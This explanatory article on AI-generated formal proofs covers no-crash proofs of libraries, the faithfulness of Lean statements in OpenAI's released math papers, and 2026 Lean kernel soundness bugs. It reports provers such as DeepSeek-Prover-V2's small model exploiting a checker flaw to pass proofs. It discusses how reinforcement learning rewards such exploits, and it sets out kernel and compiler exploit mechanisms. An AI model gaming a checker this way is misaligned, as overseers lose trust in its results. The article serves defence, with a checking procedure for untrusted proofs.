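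    the program finishes normally,
    makes no memory errors,
    and fails none of its assertions
```

The theorem shows that the program finishes and does not crash. It also shows that decompression restores the data, but only if the harness contains an assertion like the one above.

Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test harnesses do not crash, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines of Coq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They cover machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The proof for a program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

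A program that crashes on some input has no such proof, so attempts to prove the theorem also uncover bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If a library needed a fix, the theorem covers only the repaired version, and users of the old version are still exposed.

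In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, which, like Dafny, relies on an automatic solver rather than dependent types. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. The team therefore also ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. A third proof showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

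### What the 123 proofs leave out

A harness can be as weak a specification as "the output is in order". An image library that turned every picture black would pass a harness with no assertions. Claude could not exploit this in most of the proofs, because the libraries already existed. But a bug fix changes the program, and a fix that made a library reject valid files would also satisfy a theorem about crashes, so someone has to review the fixes or run the library's ordinary tests. Functions that no harness calls remain unproved. *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses, written for testing, are a good basis for verification.

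The proofs also depend on a formal model of the processor and of Linux. If the model differs from the real machine, the theorem may not hold on that machine. The model covers single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded at run time and faulty hardware among the remaining risks.

Most people also run these libraries on other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging this and describes a Lean project for x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers. The x86 task is much harder. In the simple C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 RISC-V instructions. The version that glibc, the usual Linux C library, used on the x86 test machine has 316, including 45 jumps.

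The first x86 theorem covers a small program from start to exit, but with many conditions. It assumes one processor model and that requests for memory always succeed. It also does not rule out a crash during startup. So far, the project has shown that such proofs are possible on x86, but not that they are practical for 123 libraries.

### The work that remains for people

When Anthropic's coding agent was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert as a "project manager". Agents now write most proofs without this help, and experts spend more of their time on specifications. According to *Pre-QED*, the 600,000-line proofs essentially don't need manual review, as long as the harness, the machine model and the proof checker are correct.

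How much people have to read depends on what they want to prove. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the software behind Signal's encryption at the level of machine code for ARM processors. Their theorems go far beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read older messages. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, which is still a lot to check. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

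Other projects divide the work in the same way. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people or agents translate a published cryptographic standard into Lean. The researchers then compare the translation with the original, test it and prove general properties it should have. Agents write the proofs about the code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) made all decisions about specifications themselves during 1,595 agent sessions on one function of a compression library. Agents could pass on changes to a specification only after a person had approved them.

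People also have to make sure that the proof is about the right program. Software for verifying cryptographic code can translate Rust into Lean by fixed rules, but some projects have a language model write a Lean copy of the program. Andrews and Zhang's agents copied 4,071 CPython functions this way and tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The method is therefore a good way to find bugs, but the theorems are about the copies and would be misleading if the tests missed a difference between a copy and the original.

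Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which researchers asked Claude to model the part of Etcd, a widely used database, that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude's model passed every check but was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm and had little to do with Etcd's code. Having a second language model review specifications is only a partial remedy. In a study they cite of specifications for Verus, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

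## OpenAI's 722 papers: whether the formal statement says what the paper says

A mathematical paper states its theorem in words, so a formal statement can be checked against the paper. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, all produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems. Hundreds of the papers, but fewer than half, came with Lean code.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

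The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new research.

Counts of the papers with Lean code vary. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives both around 45% of the papers (about 325) and 290 theorems. Both figures can be right if several papers share a theorem. Earlier counts were lower. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 papers checked in Lean two days after the release, and Leech and colleagues gave 42%, which is about 156 if they meant the 372 problems. OpenAI had promised to add more formalizations, so the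 total may have grown.

### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard's main point is that a checked proof establishes the formal statement and nothing else. His example amounts to this definition:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement compiles in Lean and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The real theorem assumes that a, b and c are positive.

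This mistake would probably come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that leave a statement true but too weak are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds with the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. In simplified form, three attempts to translate it are:

```
faithful   if K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K
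false      some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K
trivial    for every x in K, some y in K has f(x) ≤ f(y)
```

The false version fails when K is empty, although it follows the original sentence word for word. A good translation therefore sometimes has to add what the author left unsaid. The trivial version is true because y can be x itself, so a prover would quickly find a proof that Lean accepts. In a pilot study, 19% of machine translations from graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

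Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question about rings open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects the same of the paper on the homotopy hypothesis.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published some formalizations before they were finished. Comparator can't detect this problem because it checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so someone has to compare that statement with the paper. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release, though Buzzard had no particular reason to expect mismatches in the rest.

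### Short statements with long definitions

Reading a formal statement is easy if Mathlib already defines everything in it. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging here, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A simplified version could look like this:

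```
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is even shorter, at five lines, but much harder to check. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

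The Hodge conjecture is even harder to state formally. A proposed statement for the Formal Conjectures collection relies on over 10,000 lines of new code, because Mathlib lacks prerequisites such as the cycle class map, which connects the algebraic pieces of a geometric object with its topology.

Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's definitions is that Axiom proved the theorem. This is reasonable because a mistake can make a statement impossible to prove, but not every mistake does. For example, the statement "every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7" becomes false if 7 is replaced with 9, so no proof exists. If 9 is added to the list instead, the statement stays true, and proving it would not reveal the mistake.

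Similarly, if a definition described the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the list would normally be missing a real simple group, and the classification would be false. A definition that let in extra groups could go unnoticed, unless someone also proved that every group on the list is simple. In the worst case, one entry could be so broad that it covered every simple group and made the theorem trivial. That is very unlikely, given that the proof is 43 million lines long and follows the known argument.

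The argument is much weaker for new results. Mathematicians already knew what the classification should say, so a missing group would have blocked Axiom's agents somewhere. Nobody has the same expectations about a theorem that a model has just discovered. An agent that can change the definitions as well as the proof may also choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove. The new code for the Hodge conjecture contains only a statement, so there is no proof to serve as evidence.

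### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even if the main theorem matches, Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on a wrong factorization:

```
in the faulty proof    (x − 1)(x + 1)²
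correct                (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. We should expect this from a program that revises its translation until Lean accepts it, because if the written argument is wrong, only a different argument can pass.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's separately released proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. For an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

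Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that lemmas in the paper could still contain errors. Lean code might therefore not have exposed the sign error in the withdrawn papers. If the theorems were true, an agent might have found another proof and left the error in the text.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

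### Automatic checks and their error rates

One way to check a formal statement is to have a model translate it back into ordinary language, as on Prove2Me, but the translation can hide a mistake. A model would probably translate the ℕ in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem as "natural numbers", and many mathematicians don't count zero among them, so the sentence would look right to them. As Bastounis and colleagues note, someone would also have to check the translation back.

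Small cases expose this mistake immediately, since zero is the first value to try. They also expose an error in a translation in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026). The original says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but lacks the identity. Small cases can't expose the trivial version of the maximum theorem, however, because it is true in every case.

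Definitions can be tested similarly, by proving known facts about them. Google DeepMind's agent, for example, had to derive the first terms of each OEIS sequence. To test the definition of a sporadic group, one could prove that the group has the right number of elements.

A third approach is to prove that two formal versions are equivalent. BEq, a method from 2025, looks for Lean proofs that each version implies the other. Any two true theorems imply each other, since a proof of one can ignore the other, so BEq also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

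Zhang and colleagues tried BEq on 183 pairs of translations that model judges had accepted. An expert had also approved one translation in each pair. BEq proved 61.7% of the pairs equivalent, but only 48.9% of those whose two versions were written differently. The search found no proof for the rest, but they may still mean the same thing. BEq also needs a trusted formal version to compare against, which a new theorem usually lacks.

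Most current checks therefore use language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. LeanScorer, a judging method from 2025, agreed with the majority 76.3% of the time. Any two of the human reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the cases.

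The 91.5% agreement overstates how well the judges found errors. It includes six translations that didn't compile, which the rule rejects automatically. The reviewers found only six unfaithful translations among those that did compile, and the judges accepted two of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but high overall agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge catches most mistakes.

The same experiment measured how far compiling falls short as a test. Zhang and colleagues gave each system 227 statements from university textbooks:

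| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and drafts from another model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Giving the model error messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled but failed the test also rose, from 9 to 76. When a model revises a statement until it compiles, the statement can easily lose its original meaning. In one example, the original required a function to send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The translation required only that such a loop exist, which is always true.

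GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models, and most of its rejections seem mistaken. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected statements. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted statements, so the models' full error rates are unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

False alarms dominate when errors are rare. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then

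```
real errors among rejections  =  e(1 − m) / ( e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f )
```

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected translations are wrong. If only 1% of translations are wrong, that figure falls to 8%, so a person who checks the rejected translations will mostly be reading good ones. The share of wrong translations among the accepted ones also falls, from about 4.5% to 0.1%.

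Other tests check details that an overall grade can miss. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model compare, among other things, the objects, the direction of each implication and the order of "for every" and "there is". *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a test that changes one number in the original text and checks whether the Lean version changes with it, which can catch a translator that writes a familiar theorem from memory.

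Textbook statements mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, so these error rates tell us little about a statement that relies on thousands of lines of new definitions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark closer to that problem. It contains 460 statements with their context and formal definitions, and tests whether a judge can match each phrase with the corresponding Lean code and decide whether the two agree. The paper reports that this is difficult for models when the meaning of a phrase depends on its context.

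### The objection from authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more basic objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Friedman's view, mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying hard to doubt it. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon becomes convinced that it can't. Lean's check is a mechanical version of this doubting, but someone who reads only Lean's result has not done any of it. Friedman is also troubled that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release.

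One answer is that Lean is an authority anyone can test. A doubter can read the formal statement, compile the code and run a checker that other people wrote, although checkers can have bugs too. Learning to read statements may not take long. Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough to check later whether models had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. But authors know exactly what their theorems should state, while an outsider checking the statement of the classification has to read 5,600 lines of unfamiliar definitions.

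Mathematicians also relied on authority long before Lean, and the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem contained a flaw for decades. A proof that anyone can recheck requires less trust than one accepted on authority.

This is a good answer to the question of whether a theorem is true. It does not address Friedman's concern about understanding, because a reader can confirm that millions of lines compile without learning why the theorem holds. To learn why, people will read the written papers, and the examples from Bastounis and colleagues are a reason to read those with the usual skepticism even when Lean has checked the theorem.

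## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker

Anyone who accepts a theorem because Lean checked it is relying on Lean's kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof. The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem almost a century old. Start with a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Then repeat. Starting from 6 gives

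```
6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1
```

and the conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`. Brossard (2026) notes in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that it also used no axioms and passed both the official kernel and nanoda, the independent checker that later rechecked the Fermat proof.

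The file used a bug in the kernel to prove `False`, from which every statement follows, so it revealed nothing about the Collatz procedure. The same bug could have been used to prove the conjecture. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Leo de Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the developers pushed a fix one hour later. They released the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections* lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected.

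### The missing check

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by a list of ways to build its values, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers. It is nested if its own definition puts it inside another type. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α label

inductive Tree where
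  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree
```

`Tree` is nested because it occurs inside `Tagged Tree 5`. Before the kernel can generate the induction rule for `Tree`, it has to remove the nesting, so it replaces `Tagged Tree 5` with a temporary type:

```
TaggedTree
  | mk : Tree → TaggedTree
```

The 5 has disappeared because a value built with `mk` stores a tree and no label. The kernel checked the temporary type but not the argument it had dropped, so it would not have detected a meaningless expression in place of the 5.

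Ordinary Lean code can't exploit this, because the elaborator checks the argument first. But Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which run during compilation and can pass a definition directly to the kernel. Once the kernel has accepted a definition containing an ill-typed expression, a carefully built file can make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another, and so prove `False`. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

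### Two bugs in one file

nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. Kumar's file passed anyway because the version of nanoda was a week old and had a different bug, in its handling of projections. A projection takes a field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point, and records which type of structure it is for. The old nanoda did not compare that record with the actual value, so it could accept "the first field of a point" applied to something that wasn't a point. The file placed an expression of this kind exactly where the official kernel never looked.

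Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

A third checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean. Its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it had the same bug and would not have been a reliable backup.

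The false proof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof of an obscure lemma in a large development could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Other kernel bugs of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several soundness bugs, which could let a proof checker accept a false theorem. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find seven ways to prove a falsehood in Coq. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from August 2026, list fixes for five soundness bugs. Two of these bugs, including the Collatz bug, affected even people who used comparator, the tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement.

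Three more fixes followed in September. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), OpenAI's internal models had found the bugs, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them.

The first error was in how the kernel records which expressions are equal. Its equality test never accepts a false equation but can fail to accept a true one, so it might accept a = b and b = c but not a = c. After accepting the first two, the kernel stored a, b and c in one group and from then on also accepted a = c. That result is correct, but it depends on which equations were tested earlier. A crafted file used this inconsistency to make two parts of a definition disagree. An OpenAI agent used the bug to construct two different proofs of `False`.

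The second bug concerned extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof of "there is a prime number" might give 2 as its example, and another might give 3. If a program could extract the example, the equality of the two proofs would imply 2 = 3, so the kernel has to forbid this. To do so, it must determine whether a type is a statement. When the kernel couldn't determine this, it treated the type as not being a statement and allowed the extraction, instead of rejecting the expression.

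The third bug was in Lean's runtime, like the one Claude found underneath lean-zip. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can reuse the space once no references remain. A crafted file could push the 32-bit counter past its maximum, causing the runtime to free an object still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this led to a proof of `False`.

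All these bugs were in the official kernel or the runtime it uses. The other checkers fared differently:

| Bug | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | had the check, but an old version had another bug | same bug |
| Remembered equalities | rejected both false proofs | not reported |
| Data taken out of proofs | accepted the false proof | probably unaffected |
| Reference counter | unaffected | uses the same runtime |

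So neither independent checker was a complete safeguard. Lean's developers also added precautions against undiscovered bugs. For example, the kernel now checks the induction rules it generates and does not compute whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes.

These findings give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. Each of the three September bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one. The bugs matter to people who accept proofs from a source that might be trying to get any proof, valid or not, past the checker.

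### Hostile code during compilation

Some attacks don't need a kernel bug, because compiling a Lean file runs its metaprograms, which can do anything an ordinary program can. They could change files, add a theorem without the kernel checking it, or redefine notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean.

Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered a bug that let a metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), released six days before the Collatz fix, such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug therefore gave attackers no new ability, and it did not affect comparator, which runs the submitted code separately from the kernel. The Collatz bug was more serious because the malformed definition survives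 this separation. The exploit worked even through comparator, according to Lean's notes for the Collatz fix (2026).

### Trusting the compiler

The kernel can prove some statements by computation, such as that a particular number is prime. This can be slow, so Lean offers a faster tactic, `native_decide`, which compiles the test into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. The proof then also depends on the compiler and on any faster replacements that programmers have supplied for the functions it uses, because nobody has to prove that a replacement matches the logical definition.

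In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a function where the two differed, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function cuts a piece out of a text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes what happened with a piece one byte long at an enormous position:

```
logical definition     the empty text
compiled code          the entire original text
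```

The team used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction. Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally mean a finished proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe use of memory about three hours after the report, and corrected the disagreement itself within five days.

The kernel worked correctly here, because `native_decide` had told it to assume the false result. The assumption is visible in the list of axioms that the theorem uses:

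```
propext
Classical.choice
Quot.sound
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The first three are Lean's standard axioms, and the fourth is the result of the compiled calculation. Since Lean 4.29, the names of axioms of the fourth kind have included the theorem's name. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof* advises against permitting every name that fits this pattern when the code is untrusted, because an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name.

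### A loophole in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results

A prover can benefit from a bug in the checking software without understanding the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's faulty proofs relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. It is meant for use while writing a proof, and a proof that still contains it is as incomplete as one that contains `sorry`.

Zhu (2025) reported the `apply?` bug on the Lean community's forum in May, with an example reduced from three of DeepSeek's wrong proofs. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, one of the three was a miniF2F solution and the other two were PutnamBench solutions by the small model. Zhu pointed out that DeepSeek would have caught the wrong proofs by checking afterwards that Lean had added each theorem to its collection of proved theorems.

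The small model often combined `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. Rute (2025) explained that this combination triggers the bug. DeepSeek's paper had discussed the small model's success with cardinal numbers in a section on skills discovered through reinforcement learning. The appendix to *LeanTree* suggests instead that the small model, unlike the large one, had learned to exploit `apply?`. The effect on the published scores was probably small, as Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by a single problem.

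Proofs that exploit the bug have continued to appear since it was fixed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested the same small model in Lean 4.9.0, which predates the fix, and examined its proof of a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof looked like a normal induction, but the induction step tried several tactics and fell back on `apply?` when they failed. It compiled, and a search for the word `sorry` found nothing. The gap showed up only in the proof's list of axioms, which included `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean inserts for a missing proof.

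### Why training rewards such faults

Reinforcement learning makes accepted proofs more probable, regardless of why the checker accepted them. GRPO therefore reinforces exploits of the checker as well as exploits of a weak specification. The effect is strongest on hard theorems, where the exploit may be the only accepted attempt in its group. Unlike a real proof technique, a way to prove `False` works on every statement, including false ones. Expert iteration has a similar problem, because it adds the exploit to the training data as an example of a good proof.

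A model could come across `apply?` by chance, since it is one word and appears in ordinary Lean code. The kernel bugs are much harder to hit by accident, because they require a metaprogram and a specially built definition. A prover limited to ordinary tactics can't use them. A general-purpose agent that can write any Lean code, and may have read earlier bug reports, is a greater risk.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max bets that training against Lean will produce false proofs that get past a quick review by an expert. Max thinks this may already have happened, because OpenAI's models may have found some of the reported bugs while cheating during training rather than in a deliberate search. Lean's notes attribute the discovery of the three September bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests that those three came from a deliberate search.

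Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks during training, not just for the final scores. This need not take much extra compute, because most attempts fail to compile and only the apparent successes need the extra checks.

### How to check an untrusted proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. A careful check of such a proof has five steps:

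1. Isolate the submitted files. Keep the trusted statement elsewhere, and compile the submission only in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can change. This finds no errors, but it stops hostile metaprograms from altering the statement or the tools for the later steps.
2. Compile the proof with a current version of Lean. Errors and warnings reveal failed tactics, unfinished goals and any `sorry` in the theorem itself.
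3. List the axioms with the command `#print axioms`. This catches gaps in the lemmas that the theorem relies on, axioms that somebody added, and results taken from compiled code. It exposes both the Putnam proof with `apply?` and the one-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
4. Run comparator. It catches a theorem that differs from the trusted statement, and theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check. It also protects against Hulin's bug.
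5. Recheck the proof terms with current versions of independent checkers. This is the step that can catch a bug in the official kernel. An up-to-date nanoda rejects the Collatz file, which passes all four earlier steps in an older version of Lean.

The second step can undermine the fourth, because Lean's *Comparator* must run on a machine where nobody has already compiled the submission. Compiling it could have changed the trusted files, so the trial compilation needs its own disposable environment.

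Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission in sandboxes and exports their contents in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it checks that both files state the same theorem and define everything in the statement identically. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel. Users can also enable a check with nanoda. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly because an attacker could manipulate them. An older tool, lean4checker, does load them, so it offers less protection.

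Comparator also accepts problems in which the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. These need a further check by a person or another program. Suppose that the task is to say whether a conjecture is true or false:

```
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : Conjecture ↔ answer := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`, but could instead define `answer` as `Conjecture`. The theorem then becomes the statement that the conjecture is equivalent to itself, and comparator accepts the trivial proof.

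Comparator grew out of the same concerns as the `apply?` reports. Days after Zhu's post, Rute called for a tool that would compare a proof with a reference statement and trace its axioms without relying on `#print axioms`, which is part of the user interface and can have its own bugs. Lean's developers built comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions, with advice from the organizers. After all five steps, a user still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and the computer, and check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

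### Several kernels or a smaller one

Writing about the Collatz fix, de Moura warned that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. He recommends having several kernels, written separately. The Collatz file needed two unrelated bugs to pass two checkers, and he concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep both up to date. Lean's June 2026 slides make the more general argument that disagreements between kernels about a proof reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

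To make such comparisons routine, the developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. One of its tests, "nested-unused-param", now covers the check that was missing in July.

Using several checkers gives less protection than it would if their bugs were independent, because checkers can share a mistake. lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug from code it copied, and nanoda shared one of the September bugs. An attacker can also look for a bug in each checker and combine them in one file, as Kumar's file did.

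Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble lies in how much Lean's kernel has to do. In his blog post on the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he sees lessons in the case for kernel design.

Isabelle follows an approach that Robin Milner developed for an earlier system, LCF. The kernel is a small set of functions, and no other code can create a value of type `theorem`. Two of them might be:

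```
assume          :  statement → theorem
modus_ponens    :  theorem → theorem → theorem
```

The first turns a statement p into the theorem "p follows from p". The second takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns "q". The rest of the system, however badly written, can obtain theorems only by calling such functions, so the programming language's type checker protects the logic. The system doesn't need to keep a proof term. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, considers Lean's huge proof terms unnecessary, especially since Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal.

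Hacker News readers discussing the July post compared the kernels. HOL Light, a proof assistant that follows Milner's approach, has a kernel of about 500 lines, while Lean's has about 8,000. Much of the difference comes from recursive functions and inductive types, which HOL Light builds outside the kernel from simpler parts. A mistake in that outer code can make a definition fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Some readers defended the larger kernels because people use Coq and Lean as programming languages and want proofs to contain programs they can run. One reader replied that hardly anyone extracts programs from proof terms.

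The external checker nanoda can recheck a Lean proof only because Lean stores the proof term and can export it. Without the term, a second checker would have to rerun the original script, including all its tactics.

The bugs of July and September mostly support Paulson's criticism. Three of the four in the table involve inductive types, projections or equality by computation, and HOL Light's kernel has almost none of these features. The fourth, the overflowing reference counter, could have affected even a 500-line kernel on the same runtime.
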